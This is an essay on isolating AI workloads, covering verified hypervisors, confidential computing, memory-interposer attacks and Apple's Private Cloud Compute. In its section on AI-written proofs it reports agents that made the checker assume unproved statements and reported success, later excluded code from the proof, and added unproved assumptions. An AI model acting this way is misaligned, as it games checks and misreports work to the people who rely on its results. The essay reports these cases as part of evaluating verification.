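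According to Agache and colleagues, a Firecracker microVM also starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory, which makes it practical to run a separate kernel for every task. But Amazon's servers each ran hundreds or thousands of these microVMs, so one flaw in a host's kernel could affect every microVM on that server.

A small VMM does not reduce the damage from a flaw in the host's networking code or in KVM. A guest that can reach such a flaw may be able to take over the whole machine, just as it could with QEMU. The VMM's size affects how many ways an attacker can try to reach the host, but how much a successful attacker gains depends on the host kernel's design.

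An operator who uses Firecracker can therefore gain more by also hardening the host. Trimming the host's kernel, as Kurmus and colleagues did for a web server, could remove millions of lines of code, whereas replacing QEMU removes 1.35 million. The operator can also turn off nested virtualisation if no guest needs it. An AI lab can keep model weights and long-lived keys off the machines that run agents' code, so that a guest that reads the host's memory finds only other sandboxes' data.

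Unlike NOVA, these measures don't separate the host's networking code from its page tables. Amazon is taking an approach related to NOVA's with its Nitro Isolation Engine, which moves guest isolation into a much smaller component.

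## Can the isolating part of a cloud hypervisor be made small enough to prove correct?

Yes, researchers at Columbia University did this for a version of KVM in 2021. Amazon has offered a partly verified isolation layer in its cloud since June 2026. The proof covers the requests that create, run and remove virtual machines, but not yet the code that manages devices. Amazon has announced the layer only for servers without AI accelerators.

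### Separating policy from isolation

Most of a hypervisor's work, such as scheduling guests, moving them between servers, and handling disks and network cards, has little to do with keeping guests apart. In an ordinary hypervisor, the code that does this work can also access every guest's memory, so a flaw in networking code, such as PwnEscape, could expose a whole host.

Designers can instead split the hypervisor in two. The large part still handles decisions, drivers and business logic but can no longer access guest memory. A small layer beneath it controls the second-stage page tables and checks every request that would affect a guest. This design applies the separation kernel that Rushby proposed in 1981 to virtual machines.

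The large part of the hypervisor is outside the TCB for confidentiality and integrity, as long as guests encrypt any data that passes through it. It stays in the TCB for availability, because an attacker who takes it over can still stop a guest from running.

### SeKVM and pKVM

The Columbia researchers retrofitted this design to KVM and called the result SeKVM. Its trusted core has about 3,800 lines of code. The rest of KVM and the whole Linux kernel run with less privilege and cannot change the guests' page tables. The researchers used the proof checker Coq to prove that the core protects the confidentiality and integrity of guests' data, whatever the rest of the hypervisor does. Columbia Engineering (2021) described SeKVM as the first formally verified system for cloud computing.

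The proof was hard because several processor cores can use the same page tables at once. Proofs usually treat a series of updates as a single step. But another core might read the tables partway through, and this simplification would hide any information leaked at that moment. A new method keeps these intermediate states visible in the proof.

Google's pKVM brought a similar split to Android phones. Linux still schedules virtual machines and runs the drivers, while a core of roughly 10,000 lines stops Linux from reading a protected virtual machine's memory. pKVM is in everyday use, unlike SeKVM, but its proof is incomplete and weaker than SeKVM's. Researchers have verified pKVM's memory allocator. They have also written a specification and compared pKVM's behaviour with it at run time, which exposed several serious bugs.

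### One request to the Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon's cloud servers use the Nitro System, in which separate cards handle storage and networking and a hypervisor divides up the processor and memory. That hypervisor dates from 2017, and Amazon did not design it for verification. The Nitro Isolation Engine, a new component written in Rust, sits beneath the hypervisor. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes it as the only part of the system that mediates access to customers' data, including guests' memory, processor registers and devices.

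Suppose a customer starts a virtual machine:

1. The Nitro Hypervisor decides which server will run it and which part of that server's memory it will use.
2. The hypervisor no longer has the privilege to set up the guest's page tables, so it makes a hypercall, a request to the more privileged layer below.
3. The engine checks the request. To preserve the isolation that Amazon has proved, it must refuse to hand over memory that another guest is using privately.
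4. If the request is valid, the engine changes the page tables and returns control to the hypervisor.
5. After the virtual machine shuts down, the engine erases its memory before another guest can use it.

Guests can also make requests. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* gives the example of a virtual processor sending a request to turn itself on. The processor must already be on to send it, so the engine returns the error code `AlreadyOn` and changes nothing else. The formal specification of this trivial case is surprisingly complex because it must also account for every other error check the engine has already made.

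### What Amazon proved

Amazon's engineers used Isabelle/HOL, the proof checker also used for seL4. Their models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000 in June 2026. The first seL4 proof had about 24 lines for each line of code. At that ratio, 330,000 lines would cover an engine of about 14,000 lines, but this is a rough estimate because the proof methods differ and Amazon has not finished.

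The first group of theorems concerns what the code does. Each verified function has a contract stating what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. The proof shows that whenever the first condition holds, the function finishes without a memory error or crash, and the second condition then holds. To make the proofs manageable, the engineers wrote the engine in a subset of Rust that leaves out some advanced features.

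The second group concerns confidentiality and integrity. Amazon defines confidentiality through noninterference. Two machine states are indistinguishable to an observer if everything the observer can see is the same in both. The proof must show that if two states are indistinguishable before a step, they are still indistinguishable after it.

For example, two machines each have a public register containing 0. The first machine's private register contains 0 and the second's contains 1. An observer who sees only the public registers cannot tell the machines apart. Both machines then run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register contains 1. The public registers now differ, so the observer can work out the private values, and the program fails the test.

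A strict version of this rule would stop a guest from ever sending anything out, so the theorem allows certain releases of information. Its value depends on whether those are the right releases to allow. Chong, Dockins and colleagues describe the observer in their model as expansive, which makes the result stronger, but a proof in Isabelle cannot establish whether customers would accept a permitted release.

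The engine also runs on many cores at once, so its locks have to work. According to Mulligan's *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2025), Amazon's engineers proved the locks correct with two other tools, Iris and Verus.

### What the proof leaves out

Mulligan's announcement claimed that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". Chong and colleagues give a narrower account of what the 2026 proofs cover:

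- the main hypercalls for managing virtual machines, and various utility hypercalls;
- turning guests' virtual processors on and off;
- part of the handling of aborts, which occur when the processor cannot complete a memory access.

The proofs do not yet cover the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers devices' signals to guests, or the management of devices on PCI, the standard connection for network cards, disks and GPUs. This gap is serious because page tables alone do not confine PCI devices. seL4's history also suggests that any remaining flaws are most likely to be in the unproved parts.

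The proofs assume that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct, whereas seL4's proofs for some processors do not depend on the compiler.

The proof covers part of the Nitro Hypervisor's isolation engine, although Amazon calls the Nitro Hypervisor the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud. The design intentionally leaves the much larger code above the engine unverified, so a customer who relies on that code to keep a service running gets no guarantee from the proof.

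Outsiders can inspect some of the work. Amazon has published a white paper on the engine and its assumptions, and released its general proof tools as open source. Participants in a tutorial at a 2026 programming languages conference worked through examples from the project (PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026)). But when the engine became generally available, Saidi said only that Amazon planned to give unspecified third parties access to the source code and proofs. The security company NCC Group reviewed the Nitro System in 2023, before the engine existed.

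Access to the proof files matters more here than it might for ordinary software, because anyone who had them could have a computer check the proofs and then concentrate on reading the theorems and assumptions. Without the files, customers have to trust Amazon's account of the proofs, theorems and assumptions.

### Agents' code, but not model weights

The engine runs on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's own 192-core Arm processor, and customers do not have to turn it on. The first such machines, the general-purpose M9g and M9gd, became available on 10 June 2026 (AWS, *Amazon EC2 M9g and M9gd general purpose instances are now available*, 2026). Versions for heavier computation, C9g and C9gd, had reached Tokyo by September (AWS, *Amazon EC2 C9g and C9gd instances are now available*, 2026).

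None of these machines has a GPU or other AI accelerator, but they can run AI agents' code, and Amazon markets them for that. InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026) reported that Meta plans to use tens of millions of Graviton5 cores for its agents, and called the isolation a stronger guarantee for untrusted agent code than any competing cloud machine offers.

The guarantee applies between virtual machines that Amazon's hypervisor manages. If a company rents one large virtual machine and runs a thousand agents in containers inside it, those agents still share a Linux kernel, and the engine does nothing to separate them. For the engine to isolate them, the company would have to run each agent, or each group of agents allowed to see the same data, in its own Amazon virtual machine.

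Amazon's newest GPU servers went on sale on 1 December 2026. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reported that they use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin hardware and a new generation of Nitro card. Amazon has not announced the isolation engine for them. To prove isolation on these servers, Amazon would have to adapt its hardware model to Vera, which is NVIDIA's own processor, and finish its proofs about PCI devices.

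In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), Amazon makes a general claim of confidentiality across AI accelerators as part of Nitro's design. The slides base Nitro's protection on the separate cards, a hypervisor without a shell, logged administration and contractual terms, which are useful but not part of the proof. An AI company can therefore put its agents behind the verified layer today, but not the GPUs that hold its model weights.

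### How cheap has proof become?

Amazon kept the engine small partly so that its engineers could prove it correct. If AI makes proofs much easier to produce, engineers might be able to verify much larger systems and worry less about keeping them small.

The most striking evidence that computer-checked proofs are becoming easier to produce comes from mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents under one researcher had written in 11 days. In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by the company's staff had finished it in 24 days.

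System software is harder to verify in some ways, because a proof must describe the hardware as well. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how two MIT researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, including a file system, and runs on several cores at once. It was not designed for verification.

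The work took 102 days from the first idea, including building the proof framework. The agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and one in the official model of the RISC-V processor. The proof applies to the compiled program, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct.

If both researchers worked on it full-time, the proof took about 0.6 person-years. The first seL4 proof took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of code, so the human effort per line has fallen by a factor of roughly 15. The length of the proof per line of code has risen, to about 240 lines. The added length matters little to the people involved because a machine checks the proof, but long proofs slow down every later change.

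The table applies the pace of the xv6 project to larger systems. The first estimate assumes that effort grows in proportion to code size. The second uses Heiser's rule that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, and assumes that specification size grows in proportion to code size.

| Code to verify | Effort proportional to size | Effort proportional to size squared |
|---|---|---|
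| 10,000 lines (a small isolation core) | 5 months | 8 months |
| 900,000 lines (the trimmed web-server kernel) | 38 years | 5,100 years |
| 25 million lines (all of Linux) | 1,050 years | 3.9 million years |

More researchers and agents could work in parallel, and the tools are improving quickly. A thousandfold speed-up would cut the time needed to prove the trimmed kernel correct to two weeks on the first assumption, but only to five years on the second. Proof is now practical for almost any organisation that can keep its trusted code to around 10,000 lines. Whether it is practical for a general-purpose kernel depends on how well engineers can divide the kernel into independent parts.

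The agents were worst at dividing it up. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found them effective at proving a clear statement but "not at all good at" introducing abstractions. On the file system, for example, the agents reasoned about the raw contents of disk blocks in every function, and the specifications became too long to handle. They could finish only after the researchers made them describe files and directories instead. In other cases, an agent kept adding definitions for days without getting closer to the goal, until the researchers discarded its work and gave it a more precise goal.

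### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Most tests of AI-written proofs start with a human-written specification. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) gives agents system code in Rust and tells them to add proofs without changing the code or its specification. The best agent solved more than 80% of the 849 tasks. *SeVerus* (2026) criticizes the benchmark for also supplying the relevant lemmas, the smaller results that a proof builds on, which an agent in a real project would have to find. Writing proofs and finding lemmas are both separate from deciding what to prove.

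In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026), who works at the German security company secunet, let agents write the specifications too. Under Philipp's supervision, they wrote about 78,000 lines of security software, including encryption and network protocols, in a language designed for proof. Philipp estimates that supervising them took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable work by hand, but this is based on a single comparison of about six hours of supervision with six weeks of a junior developer's time.

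The software passed all 49,280 of its proof checks but still contained defects. In a program for secure remote login, an agent had swapped two inputs in the calculation of the encryption keys. The proof succeeded because nobody had specified their order. The program appeared to connect, but failed on the first encrypted message it exchanged with a standard program. Another agent wrote an encoder that was correct only for the smallest of several key sizes. Tests caught both mistakes.

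For most of this software, the agents had proved only that it would not crash or misuse memory. This is useful, but much weaker than proving that a protocol keeps secrets. "Verified" can describe either result, so a buyer has to ask exactly what was proved.

Agents can also undermine the proof itself. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some statements, it told the checker to assume them and reported success. When Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding code from the proof instead. On xv6, an agent changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get past a bug it had not recognised. The xv6 project's automated checks list the assumptions in a proof, but people must decide which are acceptable.

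The xv6 project shows how to give reviewers less to read. Its final theorem describes what the machine may print on its console in response to certain commands. If a specification inside the proof is wrong in a way that affects this result, the final proof fails, so reviewers can concentrate on the final theorem and the hardware model. The researchers tested that model against an emulator, a simulated processor and a real circuit board.

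The theorem covers only certain properties. A kernel that printed nothing would satisfy it, and so could a kernel that let one program leak data to another. An AI company protecting its model weights would most need proof that programs can't leak data to each other, which Amazon had to establish separately from the correctness of its code.

Even if proofs took no effort, a small core would keep its advantage because its purpose fits into a few statements, such as that one guest cannot read or change another's private data. A full operating system has hundreds of system calls, and people would have to agree on what each should do before an agent could prove anything about them. For a GPU driver, they would also need an accurate description of the GPU, which often only the manufacturer has.

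Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found that changing existing specifications was the slowest part of their work, because one change can affect many files. If the isolation layer is separate, the operator can change the drivers and scheduler above it without invalidating the isolation layer's proof.

Reducing the work needed for proofs could still change how designers divide a system. Murray and colleagues were willing to put more code inside Xen's trusted part when that made its interface simpler, and this choice becomes more attractive when code is easier to prove correct. Amazon could also extend its proofs to the device-handling code they do not yet cover. Its open-source proof tools already include an AI assistant that searches for proofs and has Isabelle check them.

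## Can confidential computing take the hypervisor out of the trusted base?

Confidential computing can take the hypervisor out of the TCB for confidentiality and integrity, but not for availability. The customer then depends more on the processor's security firmware, the manufacturer's signing keys and the software inside the guest. Someone who can attach a cheap device to the server's memory can also defeat the protection, and Intel and AMD say their products do not cover this kind of attack.

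### Locking the host out

seL4 and the Nitro Isolation Engine make the layer beneath a guest more trustworthy. Confidential computing treats that layer as hostile and uses hardware to lock it out. The processor encrypts the guest's memory, so the hypervisor sees only scrambled data there. The hypervisor still decides when the guest runs and can shut it down.

Intel's SGX, an early version of this idea, protects part of a single program, called an enclave. The first generation had only 94 MB of fast protected memory, so developers had to keep enclaves small. Newer systems, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect an entire virtual machine, which can run existing software unchanged. In TDX, trusted firmware controls the virtual machine's page tables in place of the hypervisor. In SEV-SNP, a table records the owner of each page of memory, and a separate security processor sets up the table.

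In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), Schneier explains that a TEE separates three roles: the cloud provider runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data. The hardware is necessary because a model has to work on readable data. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) reports that methods for computing directly on encrypted data were not yet practical for AI models.

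### One private prompt, step by step

Suppose a hospital sends a patient's record to a model on a rented GPU server. The steps below combine the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic with the key-release process in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key service, which may release it only to approved software.
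2. The host starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor records a measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of what the guest contains at the start.
3. The guest collects signed reports from the processor and the GPU and sends them to the key service. An attestation service compares them with a list of known-good measurements. It may ask the chip manufacturers' own services to check the reports.
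4. If everything matches, the key service sends the key in a form that only this guest can read. The guest can now decrypt the weights inside protected memory.
5. The hospital's computer checks the guest's attestation and encrypts the record with a public key that the attestation contains.
6. The host passes the encrypted record to the guest but cannot read it. The guest decrypts the record, encrypts it again for the GPU and sends it on.
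7. The GPU decrypts the record in its own memory and runs the model. The answer returns the same way, encrypted wherever the host could see it.

Some services decrypt prompts before they reach the protected guest. The weights are still safe from the provider in that case, but the prompts are not.

### What the GPU still needs from the processor

In the sixth step, the guest has to read the record before encrypting it for the GPU, so the main processor needs a TEE too. NVIDIA pairs its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with confidential virtual machines in this way. If an attacker breaks the processor's protection, the GPU's encryption does not keep the prompt secret.

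Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the accelerator holds the decryption key. The main processor then only forwards encrypted data, and none of its software needs a TEE. This is close to what the draft SL5 standard requires of accelerators. An accelerator with no security features of its own can instead become an extension of the processor's TEE, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight" because data then travels between the two chips unencrypted.

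In every version, the accelerator must turn off debugging features such as memory dumps while it handles private data. Large models run on many accelerators at once, and prompts and weights may cross the links between them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave those links out of their analysis.

### What leaves the TCB and what enters it

The table assumes that the policy is to keep prompts and weights secret on a rented server.

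| Component | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Host kernel, hypervisor and VMM | Trusted | Not trusted |
| The provider's administrators | Trusted | Not trusted, unless they can reach the hardware |
| Guest kernel, libraries and inference program | Trusted | Trusted, and must withstand a hostile host |
| Processor and its firmware | Trusted | Trusted with more: memory encryption and attestation |
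| GPU and its firmware | Trusted | Trusted with more: encryption and attestation |
| Manufacturers' keys | Sign firmware | Also vouch for each chip |
| Attestation service and its list of measurements | Not needed | Trusted |
| Service that releases the weights key | Trusted, if the owner uses one | Trusted |

Removing the host from the TCB takes out about 25 million lines of Linux, by Steinberg's count. If the guest also runs a full Linux system, about as many lines remain in the TCB. A guest kernel trimmed as much as the web server's kernel in the study by Kurmus and colleagues would have about 900,000 lines. NVIDIA's design also uses a minimal guest system.

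The customer also has to decide who checks the attestation. If the cloud provider does it, the customer is trusting the provider again. InfoQ (2026) reported that DigiCert, an outside company, provides independent attestation for Google's confidential computing service.

The key service needs the same care. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it:

- **With the cloud provider.** This is the most convenient choice. But an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account can edit the access rules and decrypt the weights outside the TEE.
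- **On the model owner's own machine.** The cloud account no longer matters, but the owner has to protect the keys and check attestation reports correctly, both of which are hard.
- **Inside the TEE.** The key never leaves protected memory. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, but some TEEs have no permanent storage in which to keep a key.

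### When the firmware fails

A flaw in the processor's firmware can put the hypervisor back in the TCB. *Mior* (September 2026) describes a flaw in how AMD's security processor sets up SEV-SNP. A malicious hypervisor could use it to read and change a guest's memory or to forge attestation reports. The attack needs only software, so physical security at the cloud provider's data center would not prevent it.

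Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list earlier problems like the one in *Mior*. Another AMD firmware flaw, from April 2026, let a malicious hypervisor compromise confidential guests, and Google fixed it without customers having to do anything. The bulletins also list several flaws in Intel's TDX firmware from February. *SKYFALL* recovered data from SEV-SNP guests through a side channel in an AMD processor's cache.

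This firmware is a natural place to use the small, closely examined code that earlier sections describe. But customers cannot easily replace it with something better, because the processor runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

### What should run inside the guest

*Confidential Inference Systems* sets out design principles and does not describe a service that Anthropic runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the program inside the TEE to be a general-purpose loader that receives a model, decrypts it and runs it. One loader can therefore serve many models and rarely has to change. Its owners can also publish the code, because it contains no secrets of its own.

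Publishing the loader matters because the parties distrust one another. The model's owner needs to know that the loader will not leak weights, and the user that it will not leak prompts. Both can read the source code, but the program that runs might differ from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program. Each party can then compile the loader and check that the result matches the published one.

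They also advise developers to start from an empty image, add only the libraries that the loader needs and examine each one. An ordinary image could include a Linux kernel, the container software Docker and machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch, and a flaw in any of these could expose the weights. Turning a whole virtual machine into the TEE is simpler, but it adds an operating system and its services to the attack surface.

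An old loader can still get the key until the key service stops accepting its measurement. If that loader has a known flaw, an attacker can start it, exploit the flaw and obtain the weights. The attestation would be genuine, so someone has to keep the list of acceptable programs up to date.

### Is a small TCB the wrong goal?

Ghosn and Kogias, in *Why I Stopped Caring About the TCB*, a paper for the SysTEX 2025 workshop, call the effort to shrink the code inside a TEE "a wild goose chase". Their argument has four steps:

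1. Nobody has formally verified all the code in a TEE, including both the application and the software that supports it.
2. People cannot audit it all either, because useful programs depend on libraries that depend on other libraries, and all of these keep changing.
3. The hardware already protects the inside of a TEE, so every attack on its secrets has to come through an interaction with untrusted code.
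4. Designers should therefore control those interactions. If a piece of code has no way to send data out, its size does not matter.

As evidence, they cite the Ahoi attacks, in which a hostile host sends a TEE malicious notifications, such as interrupts. These attacks worked both on confidential virtual machines with a full operating system and on SGX software designed to have a small TCB. The developers of the smaller systems had written simpler versions of functions such as interrupt handling, without always considering how a hostile host might abuse them.

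Ghosn and Kogias propose dividing the software in a TEE into modules and restricting what each one can access. In one design, a privileged component checks all communication. In the other, separate trusted modules handle the network and storage, and the hardware allows only approved connections to them. Attestation then covers the connections as well as the code.

The paper's title overstates its argument. A module that cannot leak secrets is outside the TCB for confidentiality, however large it is. The proposal shrinks the TCB by confining code, as Rushby did with the encryption device in 1981, rather than deleting it. Ghosn and Kogias acknowledge that their first design still depends on "a single small privileged piece of code" being correct. Their second design divides that responsibility among several trusted components, all of which must work.

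Their example of a harmless module is a mathematics library inside an inference program, which poses no risk if it cannot interact with the rest of the system. But the library helps compute an answer that has to leave the system. A faulty library could break integrity by giving a doctor a wrong result. If one process serves several users, a malicious library could also hide one patient's data in another user's answer, which the trusted network module would then encrypt and send. The operator could prevent this by giving each user a fresh process, but somebody still has to design and enforce that information-flow rule correctly.

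The first step of the argument has also weakened since 2025. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's work with AI agents suggests that a proof of the small privileged component is now realistic, although a proof of the full Linux system in a typical confidential virtual machine remains unrealistic. Ghosn and Kogias are right that developers who put such a system in a TEE need to control what leaves it, because they will not be able to check everything inside.

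### Tyche: one monitor in place of several layers

Ghosn and Kogias also helped develop Tyche, a research system from July 2025 that puts some of these ideas into practice. *Tyche* (Ghosn, Qian and colleagues, 2025) starts from a user and a model owner who distrust each other as well as the cloud provider. The user doesn't want the inference program to leak prompts, and the owner doesn't want the user to see the weights.

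With existing tools, the user could rent a confidential virtual machine, run a monitor inside it that creates a protected area for the model, and put a sandbox such as gVisor around that area. Each layer adds code to the TCB. The user has to check every layer and make sure the monitor does not give the model a hidden way around the sandbox.

Tyche replaces these layers with a single monitor that runs beneath everything else, including the provider's hypervisor. It gives each part of the system capabilities for particular memory, processor cores and devices, much as seL4 does. A program can share a region of memory with another program or give the region up completely, and Tyche's attestation shows which it did. The private prompt then takes this route:

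1. The provider's hypervisor gives up some memory to create the user's virtual machine and can no longer read that memory.
2. The user's virtual machine gives up part of its own memory to create an enclave for the model. It can no longer read that part either.
3. The model's owner checks the attestation, sees that nobody else can read the enclave, and releases the weights.
4. The user checks that the enclave can communicate only with the user's own virtual machine, and sends the prompt.
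5. The enclave computes the answer and returns it through memory that it shares with that virtual machine. It has no files or network connection through which to leak the prompt.

The monitor has about 10,000 lines of Rust, and the 4,000 that manage capabilities contain no unsafe code. The developers test this part with a fuzzer but have not formally verified it. Tyche needs no confidential-computing hardware because it uses the ordinary second set of page tables and an IOMMU. In this respect it resembles the Nitro Isolation Engine more than TDX.

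In a test with a small Llama model running on the CPU, the nested enclave was about 2% slower than plain Linux. It was ten times as fast as an SGX enclave, though the test machine had the old version of SGX with 94 MB of protected memory. Network programs slowed down more because data had to be copied between layers.

Ghosn and colleagues have not yet extended this protection to GPUs, so the 2% is weak evidence of the overhead for a large model. Tyche also depends on the hardware working correctly. It currently does not encrypt memory, so someone who tapped the connection between the processor and its memory could read the weights directly. The developers suggest adding hardware encryption, but recent attacks show that this would not be enough.

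### Attacks with physical access

Three attacks published in 2025 and 2026 use an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module. The table draws on The Hacker News (2025) for Battering RAM, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026).

| Attack | Published | Memory type | Cost of equipment | Consequence |
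|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 (older servers) | $50 | Reads or changes protected data on Intel; plants back doors in guests on AMD |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 (current servers) | Under $1,000 | Extracts secret keys, including those behind Intel's attestation |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Tampers with guests on Intel and AMD; forges attestation on Intel TDX |

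Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The $159 figure for DDRop excludes labour and research, but its developers are publishing the designs, so later attackers won't have to repeat the research.

An attacker also needs control of the host's software, which confidential computing assumes the attacker has. DDRop requires one brief visit to install the device, and the attacker can do the rest in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a technician, someone in the supply chain or a police force could get the physical access.

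These attacks exploit a compromise that manufacturers made to protect more memory. The original SGX could detect when someone had changed encrypted data or replaced it with an older copy. Intel gave up some of these guarantees to increase protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A processor with TDX or SEV-SNP can decrypt data in memory but cannot check whether it is the latest version, so DDRop can make the processor accept old data as current.

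Intel's TDX has an optional stronger mode that would stop a DDRop attacker from tampering with another customer's guest. But the attacker could still start a malicious guest and make its attestation match that of a trusted one.

TEE.fail can affect customers even if nobody has touched their servers. With keys from one machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign false attestation reports on any other. They also presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI software with no TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's check. A model owner who released weights because of such a report would be giving them to the attacker.

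AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position on scope in *TEE.fail* (2025), and it told the researchers that an update could not change the memory encryption on existing processors. Arm also considers attacks like Battering RAM out of scope.

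The manufacturers are consistent about this, but their customers could easily misunderstand what they are buying. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026) describes the goal of Intel's TDX as protecting workloads "even against compromised hypervisors or malicious insiders". That covers insiders who attack through software, but not those who have physical access to the server and attach an interposer.

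Customers can defend themselves by accepting only processors they know are in a secure building, but attestation reports what software is running, not where. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden had found a way to divert a user's connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. None of the seven methods they tested for tying an attestation to a connection prevented this. The problem affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, among other systems.

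### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple planned for physical attacks from the start. *Private Cloud Compute*, from 2024, describes servers that run AI requests too large for a phone. They use Apple's chips and a cut-down version of its operating systems, with no remote shells, debugging tools or general-purpose logging. Only a fixed set of approved measurements and log entries can leave the server, so an administrator has no built-in way to see a user's request, even during an outage.

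The server runs only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add more while it is running. It deletes each request after answering it. It also encrypts its data storage with a new random key after every restart, which makes any data left from before the restart unreadable.

Apple adds the fingerprint of every software release to a public log from which nobody can remove an entry undetected. A phone encrypts its request only for servers whose attestation matches the log. Apple also publishes the software, but may wait up to 90 days after logging its fingerprint, so outside experts might discover a bad release only after it had handled requests. They get all the compiled programs but only some of the source code.

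To make physical tampering harder, Apple photographs components at high resolution, seals each server with a tamper switch and checks it again on arrival, with an outside observer present. It also limits what an attacker could gain from compromising one server. An outside relay hides the user's internet address, and each phone encrypts its request for only a few servers. If each request were encrypted for 10 of 1,000 servers, chosen without regard to the user's identity, an attacker with one compromised server could decrypt at most about 1% of requests and could not choose whose.

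In 2024 the security company Trail of Bits judged Apple's design far better than many others. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) noted that Apple could keep its promise to retain no data only if it used the servers to run models and not to train them.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* counts every component as part of the TCB, from the firmware through the host and guest operating systems to the application, even though this hardware would have allowed Apple to declare Google's hypervisor untrusted and leave it out. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Apple and Google also built an open-source version of the host's software so that outsiders can inspect it.

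Apple's approach inside the guest is close to what Ghosn and Kogias recommend. A separate process does the first reading of data from the network, the step a malicious request would attack first. The secret keys are in another confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. The shared inference software restarts often, which limits how long an intruder could stay.

Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Apple can add entries, but nobody can secretly change existing ones. For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers. An attacker who used DDRop to forge Intel's report would still have to get past the second manufacturer's check. These measures would not stop someone from attaching an interposer to a server already in the ledger, so Apple still depends on Google to guard the building.

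## What stays trusted, and what does correct isolation fail to stop?

Even with a tiny, proven hypervisor, an AI server still depends on its GPU driver and firmware, its network cards, and the controller that can restart and reflash it. Isolation also enforces only the rules people set. It won't stop an agent from sending secrets over a permitted connection, an attacker from logging in with an administrator's password, or a supplier from delivering tampered software.

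### The controller beneath the hypervisor

An attacker who takes over a server's management controller can restart the server with a different hypervisor, so they do not need a flaw in the original.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines how well common security standards fit data centres that train leading AI models. The think tank concluded that these standards were not designed for AI training and that management systems are one of the gaps. An attack that compromises one management controller may spread to servers across the whole cluster.

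The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as Tier 0, the class of systems that can control all the others. Operators should isolate this network, restrict and monitor access to the controllers, and vet the companies that supply their firmware.

Attestation also helps, because a key service can withhold the weights key from a server that starts with the wrong hypervisor. But the attacker can still shut the server down or use the controller to attack other parts of the machine. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) study confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100 GPU in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They assume that an attacker can reach the GPU's settings through the controller and can try to replace its firmware.

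A small hypervisor does not make the controller safer. Operators can apply the same principle to the controller by switching off functions they do not use, such as remote consoles.

Network cards and switches run firmware too, and in a training cluster most traffic flows between machines inside the building. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that the links between accelerators have no point where an operator could inspect this traffic, and that monitoring tools made for office networks may not keep up with its volume. Encrypting data before it reaches the network card removes the card and the switches from the TCB for confidentiality, as long as an IOMMU confines the card.

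### How large are the GPU's driver and firmware?

GPU drivers are among the largest pieces of privileged code on an AI server, and some of the code that controls the GPU is outside the driver.

| Component | Size | Is the source code public? |
|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.2 (July 2026) | Over 43 million lines | Yes |
| AMD's GPU driver in Linux | About 6.35 million lines | Yes |
| Nova, a new Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs | About 6,900 lines at Linux 6.19-rc1 | Yes |
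| NVIDIA's control firmware for three GPU generations | 62 MB of compiled files | No |

The Linux total comes from Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026), and the figure for AMD's GPU driver, the largest driver in the kernel, comes from OSTechNix. AMD's driver makes up about 15% of the kernel's code, but it supports many GPU models, and some of its lines may be lists of constants that describe the hardware. Such lists made up much of the trusted code in *Glider* (2014), an experimental GPU driver.

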